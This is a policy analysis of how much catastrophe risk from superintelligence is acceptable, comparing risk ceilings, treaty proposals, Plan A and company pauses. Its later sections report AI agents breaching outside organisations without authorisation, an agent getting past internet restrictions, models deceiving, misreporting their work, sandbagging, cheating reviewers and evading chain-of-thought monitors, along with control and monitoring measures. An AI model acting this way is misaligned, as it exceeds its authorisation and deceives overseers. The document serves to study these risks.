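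A fixed baseline also helps. For its "High" threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so the company can't excuse a new model on the grounds that last year's was almost as dangerous. If the baseline instead includes competitors' future systems, two companies about to release models that would help terrorists equally can each say that its own model adds nothing because the other's is coming anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

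A limit on marginal risk also suits some dangers better than others. If criminals can already use one model to write malicious software, a second model of the same quality may add little risk. But if each of two superintelligences has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control, launching both creates an almost 4% chance that at least one escapes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures misuse against a world without AI, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. A limit on absolute risk makes more sense for loss of control, which is central to the acute risk period.

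### When a ceiling makes the world less safe

The main objection to a fixed ceiling is that it ignores the risk of not deploying. A country that refuses to build a nuclear plant may burn more coal, and coal pollution kills people every year. Similarly, a ceiling on AI could leave people exposed for longer to disease, war and other developers' systems.

In Binder's model, waiting to meet a very low risk ceiling can increase the total chance of catastrophe. In the main example, waiting 30 years for the risk to fall from 20% to 1% gives a total chance of about 4%. Waiting for the risk to fall to Compton's ceiling of three in a million takes about 111 years and raises the total to more than 10%, nearly all of it from the wait.

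A defender of the ceiling can reply that the background hazard isn't fixed. If much of it comes from other people's AI, a ceiling that applies to everyone lowers it. If regulation and other measures brought the hazard down to the natural level of one in a million a year, Binder's formula would put the greatest acceptable risk at about 1 in 100,000, and waiting to meet Compton's limit would add almost nothing to the total risk. A very low ceiling is therefore reasonable if the wait can be made very safe, but otherwise it can be disastrous.

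This reply doesn't address the benefits people lose in the meantime, including the longer lives that matter so much in Bostrom's calculations. Caputo and colleagues agree that lost benefits should count in principle, but for now they would concentrate on harm because a particular system's benefits are so hard to predict. That is a weak reason to leave benefits out, since the chance of catastrophe is also hard to predict. Acemoglu and Lensman's point about irreversible harm is a better reason, since a country that wrongly rejects a useful technology can usually adopt it later.

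The case for a ceiling is much weaker when only one company obeys it, because its restraint does little to reduce the risk from other developers. In Gan's model, a government that also limits the delay can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough. In Binder's example, governments would have to cooperate for more than a century to hold every developer to Compton's limit.

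## Halting or slowing development until the risk is small

Because one company's restraint does so little, some writers want every country to halt or slow AI development together until the risk is small. Most of them hope people will eventually build superintelligence, but they disagree with Bostrom, and with each other, about how safe it has to be first.

### Stopping everyone by treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods and knowledge remotely like today's. On this view, waiting would make a launch safer only if people used the time to develop different methods and a much better understanding of AI.

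If they are right, waiting is worthwhile even if it is dangerous. If launching now has a 5% chance of success, Binder's limit on waiting implies that it could be worth enduring a 1% yearly hazard for up to about 300 years, provided that the launch eventually became safe.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates this claim about danger from the case for a treaty. Governments would also need reasons to think that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that they need it now. According to the paper, the book argues for these two points far less fully than for the danger.

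In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI try to work out what such a treaty would involve. Their premise, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, is weaker than the book's claim. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, while people continue to use existing AI.

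The treaty would limit each training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already behind the frontier by 2026, took about four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues prefer cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous.

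Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips. Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing AI systems or training new ones.

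Limits on computing power alone wouldn't work for long, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce an AI as capable as the largest permitted run produces today. A single breakthrough could bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by about a factor of seven.

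The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to make the halt last. They think governments could verify the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt its AI projects by other means.

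Almost every country would have to take part in a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably delay development by a couple of years.

### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. A single, globally monitored project might then cautiously build superintelligence. The whole process could take decades.

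These conditions would make a launch much safer, but they don't set a limit on the risk. Researchers could have an excellent record with weaker systems and still face a 5% chance of failure with the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% risk, but they don't say whether 5% or 1% would be acceptable.

A 10% risk also justifies a shorter halt than the book's near-certainty does. If launching now has a 90% chance of success, even a thirty-year halt that made the launch completely safe would improve humanity's chance of survival only if the background hazard were below about 0.35% a year. Someone who expects a 10% risk and a fairly dangerous wait should therefore want a shorter halt. Scher and colleagues allow for one. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer in case that isn't enough.

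Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues still think the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

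The treaty could also fail after governments had made these sacrifices. If leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build their own. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but that further AI progress could undermine them. They wanted to halt development before AI could do much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. AI already does a good deal of this research at Anthropic, so a treaty adopted now might need these more intrusive controls.

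### Consensus and public consent

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it. According to Scher and colleagues, the ban would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Signatories did not have to agree on a treaty, a limit on chips or an estimate of the danger.

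Under the Statement, the ban would continue if only one of the two conditions were met. Scientists might agree that a launch was safe while most people still opposed it, as Haggstrom expects they would at a 1% risk. Or voters might support a launch against the advice of most scientists because they were tired of waiting.

The scientific condition doesn't specify how safe is safe enough. Suppose nearly all experts agreed that a launch had a 2% chance of killing everyone. Some signatories would surely say that this consensus about the risk wasn't a consensus on safety. Others might accept 2% if they thought waiting was becoming dangerous.

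The campaign group PauseAI (2024) had already made a similar proposal, to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It thought individual countries, particularly the United States, should start at once, but a long pause would have to be global. Developers have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the same rule would now prevent them from training any new leading model.

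### A slower route to 2040

In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues propose slowing AI development rather than halting it completely. Their proposal, Plan A, is a story in which American leaders make good choices and other countries pursue their own interests. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan, and puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments don't act. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the same development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

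| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | An American president decides to seek a deal with China |
| Early 2030s | Both governments gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability |
| Mid-2030s | They hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts |
| Around 2040 | People give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

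80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan with no single body in charge. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other governments could see what those companies were doing. Existing companies would continue to train and sell AI, but they would have to publish their training methods and show the public, in real time, what was happening in their research data centres. Customers' conversations would remain private.

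Kokotajlo prefers total research transparency to monthly inspections, because a company could misbehave between inspections or persuade a few officials that dangerous work was harmless. If everyone could see the research, competitors could point out dangers, and they would have the expertise and motive to do so. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time over safety.

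In Plan A, the AI Futures Project would publish new algorithms so that nobody could gain a secret lead. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would do nearly the opposite and suppress them, because new algorithms could let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. Publication is the better policy if the dangerous discoveries need enormous data centres to exploit, but it could be disastrous if a discovery would let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A does aim to slow the search for new algorithms, but nobody could withdraw one after publication.

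The two countries would also be able to destroy each other's new data centres. Chips in the United States might stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and vice versa. Alternatively, China could build its data centres in Canada and the United States could build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize them without attacking its rival's territory. These arrangements are meant to deter cheating and to leave both countries with roughly their old computing power if the deal fails.

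If a Chinese company developed a method that American officials considered dangerous but the Chinese regulator approved, Kokotajlo expects that the United States would object, then perhaps impose tariffs. He expects it to destroy Chinese data centres only as a last resort, since China could destroy American ones in return. The effective limit on risk would be the level at which a rival would rather lose part of its own economy than let the work continue.

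The level of risk a government would tolerate from a rival's AI work could be quite high. To use invented numbers, if the American government thought losing its new data centres was as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe, it would tolerate Chinese work with a 4% risk. Kokotajlo expects the loss to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI. The tolerated risk would then grow too, just as AI was becoming more capable.

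### What people would have to show at each step

Plan A requires much stronger evidence of safety for superintelligence than for the expert-level systems of the mid-2030s. The first of these expert-level systems might not be fully aligned. The argument for their safety rests mainly on keeping them under control, as the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

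The AI systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams would test the defences by attacking them, and researchers would build some deliberately misaligned systems to check that these couldn't escape. Alexander doesn't think such measures would hold a superintelligence, so AI capabilities would be capped at the expert level.

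Billions of these systems would then work on alignment. People would first have to get them to do the research honestly, the difficulty Bowkis and colleagues raised about automated research. Plan A gives people years to check the results, whereas Greenblatt's rushed handoff might leave a month or two.

People would have to be very certain that an AI was fully aligned before giving it control of anything like nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese government would still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence would have to meet an even higher standard, an alignment method that provably works on superintelligence. In the story, this happens in 2040, but Alexander thinks that if trustworthy AI asked people to wait until 2100, they should.

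Despite these standards, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Even if people insist on near-certainty at every step, the risk could still be high because they can be confident in a mistaken judgment.

Greenblatt's 7% for a cooperative world is lower than Kokotajlo's 15% partly because it counts only takeover by misaligned AI. Neither figure is a limit on acceptable risk. Kokotajlo would accept 15% because he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and he would presumably choose a safer plan if he knew of one that governments would follow.

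### Why not stop completely?

The AI Futures Project also considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of its work, people should prefer a shutdown if they expect a deal to last and don't expect building more capable AI early in the deal to help much with safety.

Kokotajlo doubts that a shutdown would last. Arms control has a mixed record. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but that the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He thinks that if governments spent fifty years doing nothing, a shutdown deal would probably collapse and leave the world where it started.

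Secret projects are another reason to continue development. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI. If the open projects kept advancing, they could stay ahead of a hidden one, though it would also learn from whatever they published.

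Alexander adds that during a delay the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers accumulates while the risk from AI falls, until further delay does more harm than good. This is Binder's comparison in words. Alexander guesses that this point will come after decades rather than centuries, but he gives no figure for either risk.

Kokotajlo concedes the main argument for a shutdown, which is that regulators can't wrongly approve a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build. He says people who are very afraid of such mistakes should therefore support a shutdown. He might come to support one himself if it proved easier to agree on and more stable than Plan A.

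### Could a failed deal be worse than no deal?

Under Plan A, countries would build vast numbers of chips while limiting what people did with them. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, AI could improve far faster than it would have without a deal. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, suggested that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take a day.

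Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, doubts that the threat to destroy data centres would stop countries from breaking a deal to halt or slow AI development. A country under nuclear attack has strong reason to retaliate, but a country whose rival breaks an AI deal might hold off to protect its own economy, and the rival might count on that. Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and let software improve, since anyone who later broke the deal would need years to build more computing power.

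Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he sees three drawbacks. People can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. New AI designs are more likely than extra copies of a familiar one to break existing safety methods. And a safe AI might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, which would be easier to supply if people had kept building chips.

He also expects that a collapse of the deal would follow years of safety research and public scrutiny, so the second race would start from a better position than the first. That seems right, but whether that advantage is enough depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a deal. In one exchange about the plan, its defenders estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before people reached the final stage.

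Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a deal and 10% with a deal that holds. If half of all deals collapse, making one still reduces the total risk unless the risk after a collapse is above 90%. If the risk is instead 10% without a deal and 2% with one that holds, the same chance of collapse means that a deal increases the total risk if the risk after a collapse is above 18%. Somebody who thinks the present danger is modest can therefore have more reason to worry about a failed deal.

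### Could people hold AI at the level of human experts?

Some readers doubt that millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts could exist for years without one of them, or someone using them, producing superintelligence. Under Plan A, AI would improve through the early 2030s and stay at the expert level for only about five years, so one reader's description of this as holding back an explosion for fourteen years is an overstatement. But those five years would be the hardest, with AI doing most of the world's work.

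The plan's defenders reply that rival companies and governments would notice forbidden research in an open data centre. They estimate that a hidden project would have perhaps a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading company had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching the expert level undetected by 2040. The sceptic isn't persuaded, because he expects people to lose control of so many brilliant systems whatever the rules.

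Kokotajlo has a more general reply to people who worry about small hidden projects. If a government could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months with theirs, so the present race must be even more dangerous than he thinks. This is a sound argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't show that Plan A would work in such a world, where a research ban like the one MIRI proposes might be the only deal worth making.

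Semafor's *View* objected to Plan A on political grounds, comparing it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. The people who proposed the plan don't expect it to happen either, and put the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%. One obstacle is that the United States might refuse to give up its lead, and China might refuse a deal that made that lead permanent.

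Worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Neither involves inspecting data centres or limiting training. The same week, Trump said the country wasn't going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press in "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution".

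### An extra year or two

The mildest proposals come from AI companies. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for "an extra year or two". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. In September 2026, ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same.

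By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until August 28. OpenAI described both steps in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026).

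OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and it defined that category broadly. The Press Trust of India reported this in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Reuters reported that decision in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports".

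These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop without a treaty, even in a close race. But each pause followed a particular failure and affected only one company. OpenAI's condition for resuming was that it be confident in its safeguards, and neither company is known to have named a probability of catastrophe at which it would stop or start again. A company that waits for visible failures could also miss the kind Kokotajlo warns about, in which a misaligned AI hides its aims until it no longer has to.

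### How close this comes to the case for an early launch

Amodei's request is close to what Bostrom recommends for people who care only about those alive today. Bostrom puts the best pause at 1.3 years if AGI already exists and carries a 20% risk, and at 6.3 years if the risk is 80%. The 6.3-year pause is longer than Amodei asked for and roughly as long as Plan A would hold AI at the expert level.

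Plan A also weakens Bostrom's main reason to hurry, because people wouldn't have to wait for superintelligence to get better medicine. The AI Futures Project expects expert-level AI to double the economy about once a year, and Alexander hopes it would cure cancer by 2035. Only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs, but governments would share out the proceeds.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 19%. If expert-level AI lowered yearly deaths from 2.5% to 0.5% of the population, that maximum would fall to about 4%, because far fewer people would die during the wait. A person who cared only about people alive today would then have good reason to support a long pause at the expert level.

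MIRI's proposed treaty would still allow existing AI and new systems for narrow tasks. These might bring some of the benefits of transformative AI, but probably not most. Scher and colleagues would give up the rest because they don't trust anyone to control AI that can do the work of the best human researchers.

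## How fast delay reduces the risk, and how dangerous the wait is

A pause is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the launch risk faster than danger builds up in the meantime. Both rates are largely guesswork. In the main example of Binder's model, safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Gan assumes much faster safety progress, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost none from methods like today's. People who agree about everything else can therefore differ by decades on when to launch.

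### Fast gains on failures that people can measure

The best evidence for fast progress is Chen and colleagues' study of automated safety researchers, first published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since dropped "reliably" from the title and restricted it to "well-characterized" failures.

For each of ten failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each copy proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. Methods were scored by the share of the gap they closed between the original model and perfect performance, averaged over three to five tests. The average was zero unless the method improved on every test. Automated monitors rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model, and an evaluator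 disqualified those that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up under Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

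The human researchers were at a disadvantage. The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to write down a method but couldn't test or revise it. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but their result was the best of about 150 attempts, so part of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Cost may matter more, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher earned $150 an hour.

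A developer with a dangerous new system would want to use AI to align a system more capable than the AI doing the work. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early copy of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the copy's Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet because it was optimising directly for the Petri score. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive heavy further training.

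There is also some evidence from a less clearly defined problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that AI agents had outperformed people at finding ways to do this. People face a similar problem in overseeing AI smarter than themselves.

These results make it more plausible that progress will come in a burst after AGI arrives, as Bostrom expects. Once researchers have the system and a good way to score it, they can run hundreds of experiments in days. But this reduces only the risks that the tests cover. If known, measurable failures made up a fifth of a 20% launch risk, removing 85% of them would still leave a total risk of 16.6%. Nobody knows the real share, which could be close to nothing or nine-tenths.

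Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect slower progress on the rest. Some failures have no tests because weaker models barely showed them. Others may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so alignment could fall behind. Good tests are also essential, because methods the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise.

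Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Mostly, an agent resubmitted unchanged work to try for a higher score by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder could make safety progress look faster than it was.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish research that finds no solution from research that contains undetected errors. Developers who find no solution know they have failed and can keep waiting, but those who miss errors launch with false confidence. For example, a company might start with a 20% launch risk and a background hazard of 0.1%, and believe its work is cutting the launch risk by 50% a year. Under Binder's rule it would launch after about seven years, thinking the risk was about 0.15%. If its work was actually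 cutting the risk by only 10% a year, the risk at launch would still be nearly 10%.

### Setbacks when the model changes

Chen and colleagues' main experiments show how quickly AI can repair a model that otherwise stays the same. Companies keep replacing their models, though, and a new one can be safer in some ways and worse in others.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately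 do badly on tests without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected.

OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI still describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" in the model card, which is quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

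Better alignment doesn't necessarily make up for worse monitoring. If the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned falls from 4% to 2%, but the chance that its developers miss the problem rises from 25% to 75%, the chance of an undetected dangerous model rises from 1% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones for Astra.

The trend could get worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A standard would probably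 reduce efficiency somewhat, but that seems worth accepting to keep one of the few direct ways to check what a model is doing.

Even the claim that Astra is better aligned depends on the test. In simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it makes it hard to say whether the new model reduced the overall risk.

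The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse by OpenAI's own standards. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also did worse in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, though the newspaper couldn't identify them.

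The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the setback. If greater persistence caused it, some of the work that makes agents more useful also makes them less safe, and a company that stopped adding capabilities could make faster safety progress. That would support pausing once AGI is in hand, as Bostrom proposes, and spending years at the expert level, as in Plan A. It would also make the rate of safety progress during a commercial race a poor guide to the rate during a pause.

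None of these results measures the probability of catastrophe. Deception scores and counts of flagged actions could improve while the chance of an AI takeover stayed the same. Estimating s from these results would require knowing how much each failure contributes to that chance.

### What more safety research might buy

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, supplies the missing link by assumption. The paper uses the same 18-month AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's work on risk ceilings, and asks where a laboratory should find more computing power for safety. At first the laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The monthly hazard is

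[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where F is the AI's capability and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The state risk, h, comes from each month spent running a system at that level, and k is the step risk of each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

At the usual level of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month. If capability stood still, the hazard would halve every eight months, a fall of about 64% a year. Extra computing power has a limited effect because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety. Doubling safety's share of computing power speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving safety all of it would less than triple the rate of learning.

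A regulator could still reduce the risk a lot without any delay by moving computing power from customers to safety work. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the laboratory can raise the share of its computing power used for safety to 14.8% throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third and returning to 5% halfway through lowers the chance further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. For someone whose initial estimate is 25%, this second approach lowers it to 14%.

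At this budget, slowing capability research as well would reduce the risk by less than one additional percentage point, but it helps more when society is willing to give up more. If customers give up 69% of the value of their services, front-loaded safety research alone lowers the risk to 30%. Adding a slowdown in capability research lowers it to 21%, with a delay of less than three months.

These results depend on the 0.086 figure, which Gan again derived from the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of a strict safety regime. The model provides no independent evidence that safety work is that productive. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. In a version where the danger continues afterwards, a fixed plan with the 11.5% budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

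Companies don't have good records of how much safety research they do. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, but Gan describes the labels behind that estimate as best-effort.

### Natural, nuclear and biological hazards

The non-AI risks of waiting are a little easier to estimate. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural hazards, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Together these are about 0.035% a year, nearly all of it from pandemics. Adding his figures for environmental damage and for other and unforeseen human-made dangers brings the total to about 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% in the main example of Binder's model.

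Later estimates are mostly lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave median chances of human extinction by 2100 of 0.55% from nuclear war and 1% from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions, gave 0.074% and 0.01%. Adding the two risks together gives about 0.02% a year for the specialists and 0.001% for the superforecasters. These estimates should be somewhat lower than Ord's because they cover only extinction, but that difference in definition can't explain the roughly twentyfold gap between the two groups.

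These hazards give someone who cares about humanity's long-run survival little reason to hurry. At a hazard of 0.035% a year, a ten-year pause is worthwhile even if it only reduces launch risk from 20% to 19.7%. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's limit on acceptable risk falls to about 0.35% using Ord's three figures and about 0.01% using the superforecasters'.

These risks are an even weaker reason to hurry for someone who counts only people alive today. The tournament's specialists gave an 8% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If such a war killed exactly a tenth, that chance would add about 0.01 percentage points to the average person's yearly risk of death, which is already about 0.8%. On that view, a treatment for ageing would do far more than nuclear disarmament to make waiting acceptable.

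### Dangers from weaker AI

AI short of superintelligence could add much more to the hazard, and most of the evidence about it is very recent. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites, including a data portal for the national health insurance scheme, without permission in June 2026. The agents didn't reach individual medical records, but the government didn't learn of the breaches until almost three months later.

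Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached the systems of Indian organisations while doing research and evaluations. None of the organisations noticed, according to The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The developers found every case in their own reviews, and an official said the damage was fairly limited. The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two companies could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, but that number is unconfirmed.

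These cases are a poor basis for estimating the yearly chance of catastrophe. The agents seem mostly to have been overstepping while doing the work people gave them, and getting into a badly protected database is a long way from taking over the world. But the absence of a disaster isn't very reassuring either, because if each of a hundred incidents had a 3% chance of becoming catastrophic, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all of them safely. The next generation of agents will also be more capable than the agents in these cases.

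The way the incidents came to light is more worrying than the damage, because if only developers can find them, a company that doesn't look will appear to have had none. Even a prompt warning may not be enough. When an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions on September 20, monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. In a separate review, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the fixes.

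Several of these incidents happened during research, training or evaluation, so holding back a public launch wouldn't have prevented them. A company can make the wait safer by running its AI less, but then the AI does less safety research. Running thousands of automated researchers would speed up safety progress and also increase the danger. Anthropic's blog also describes a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

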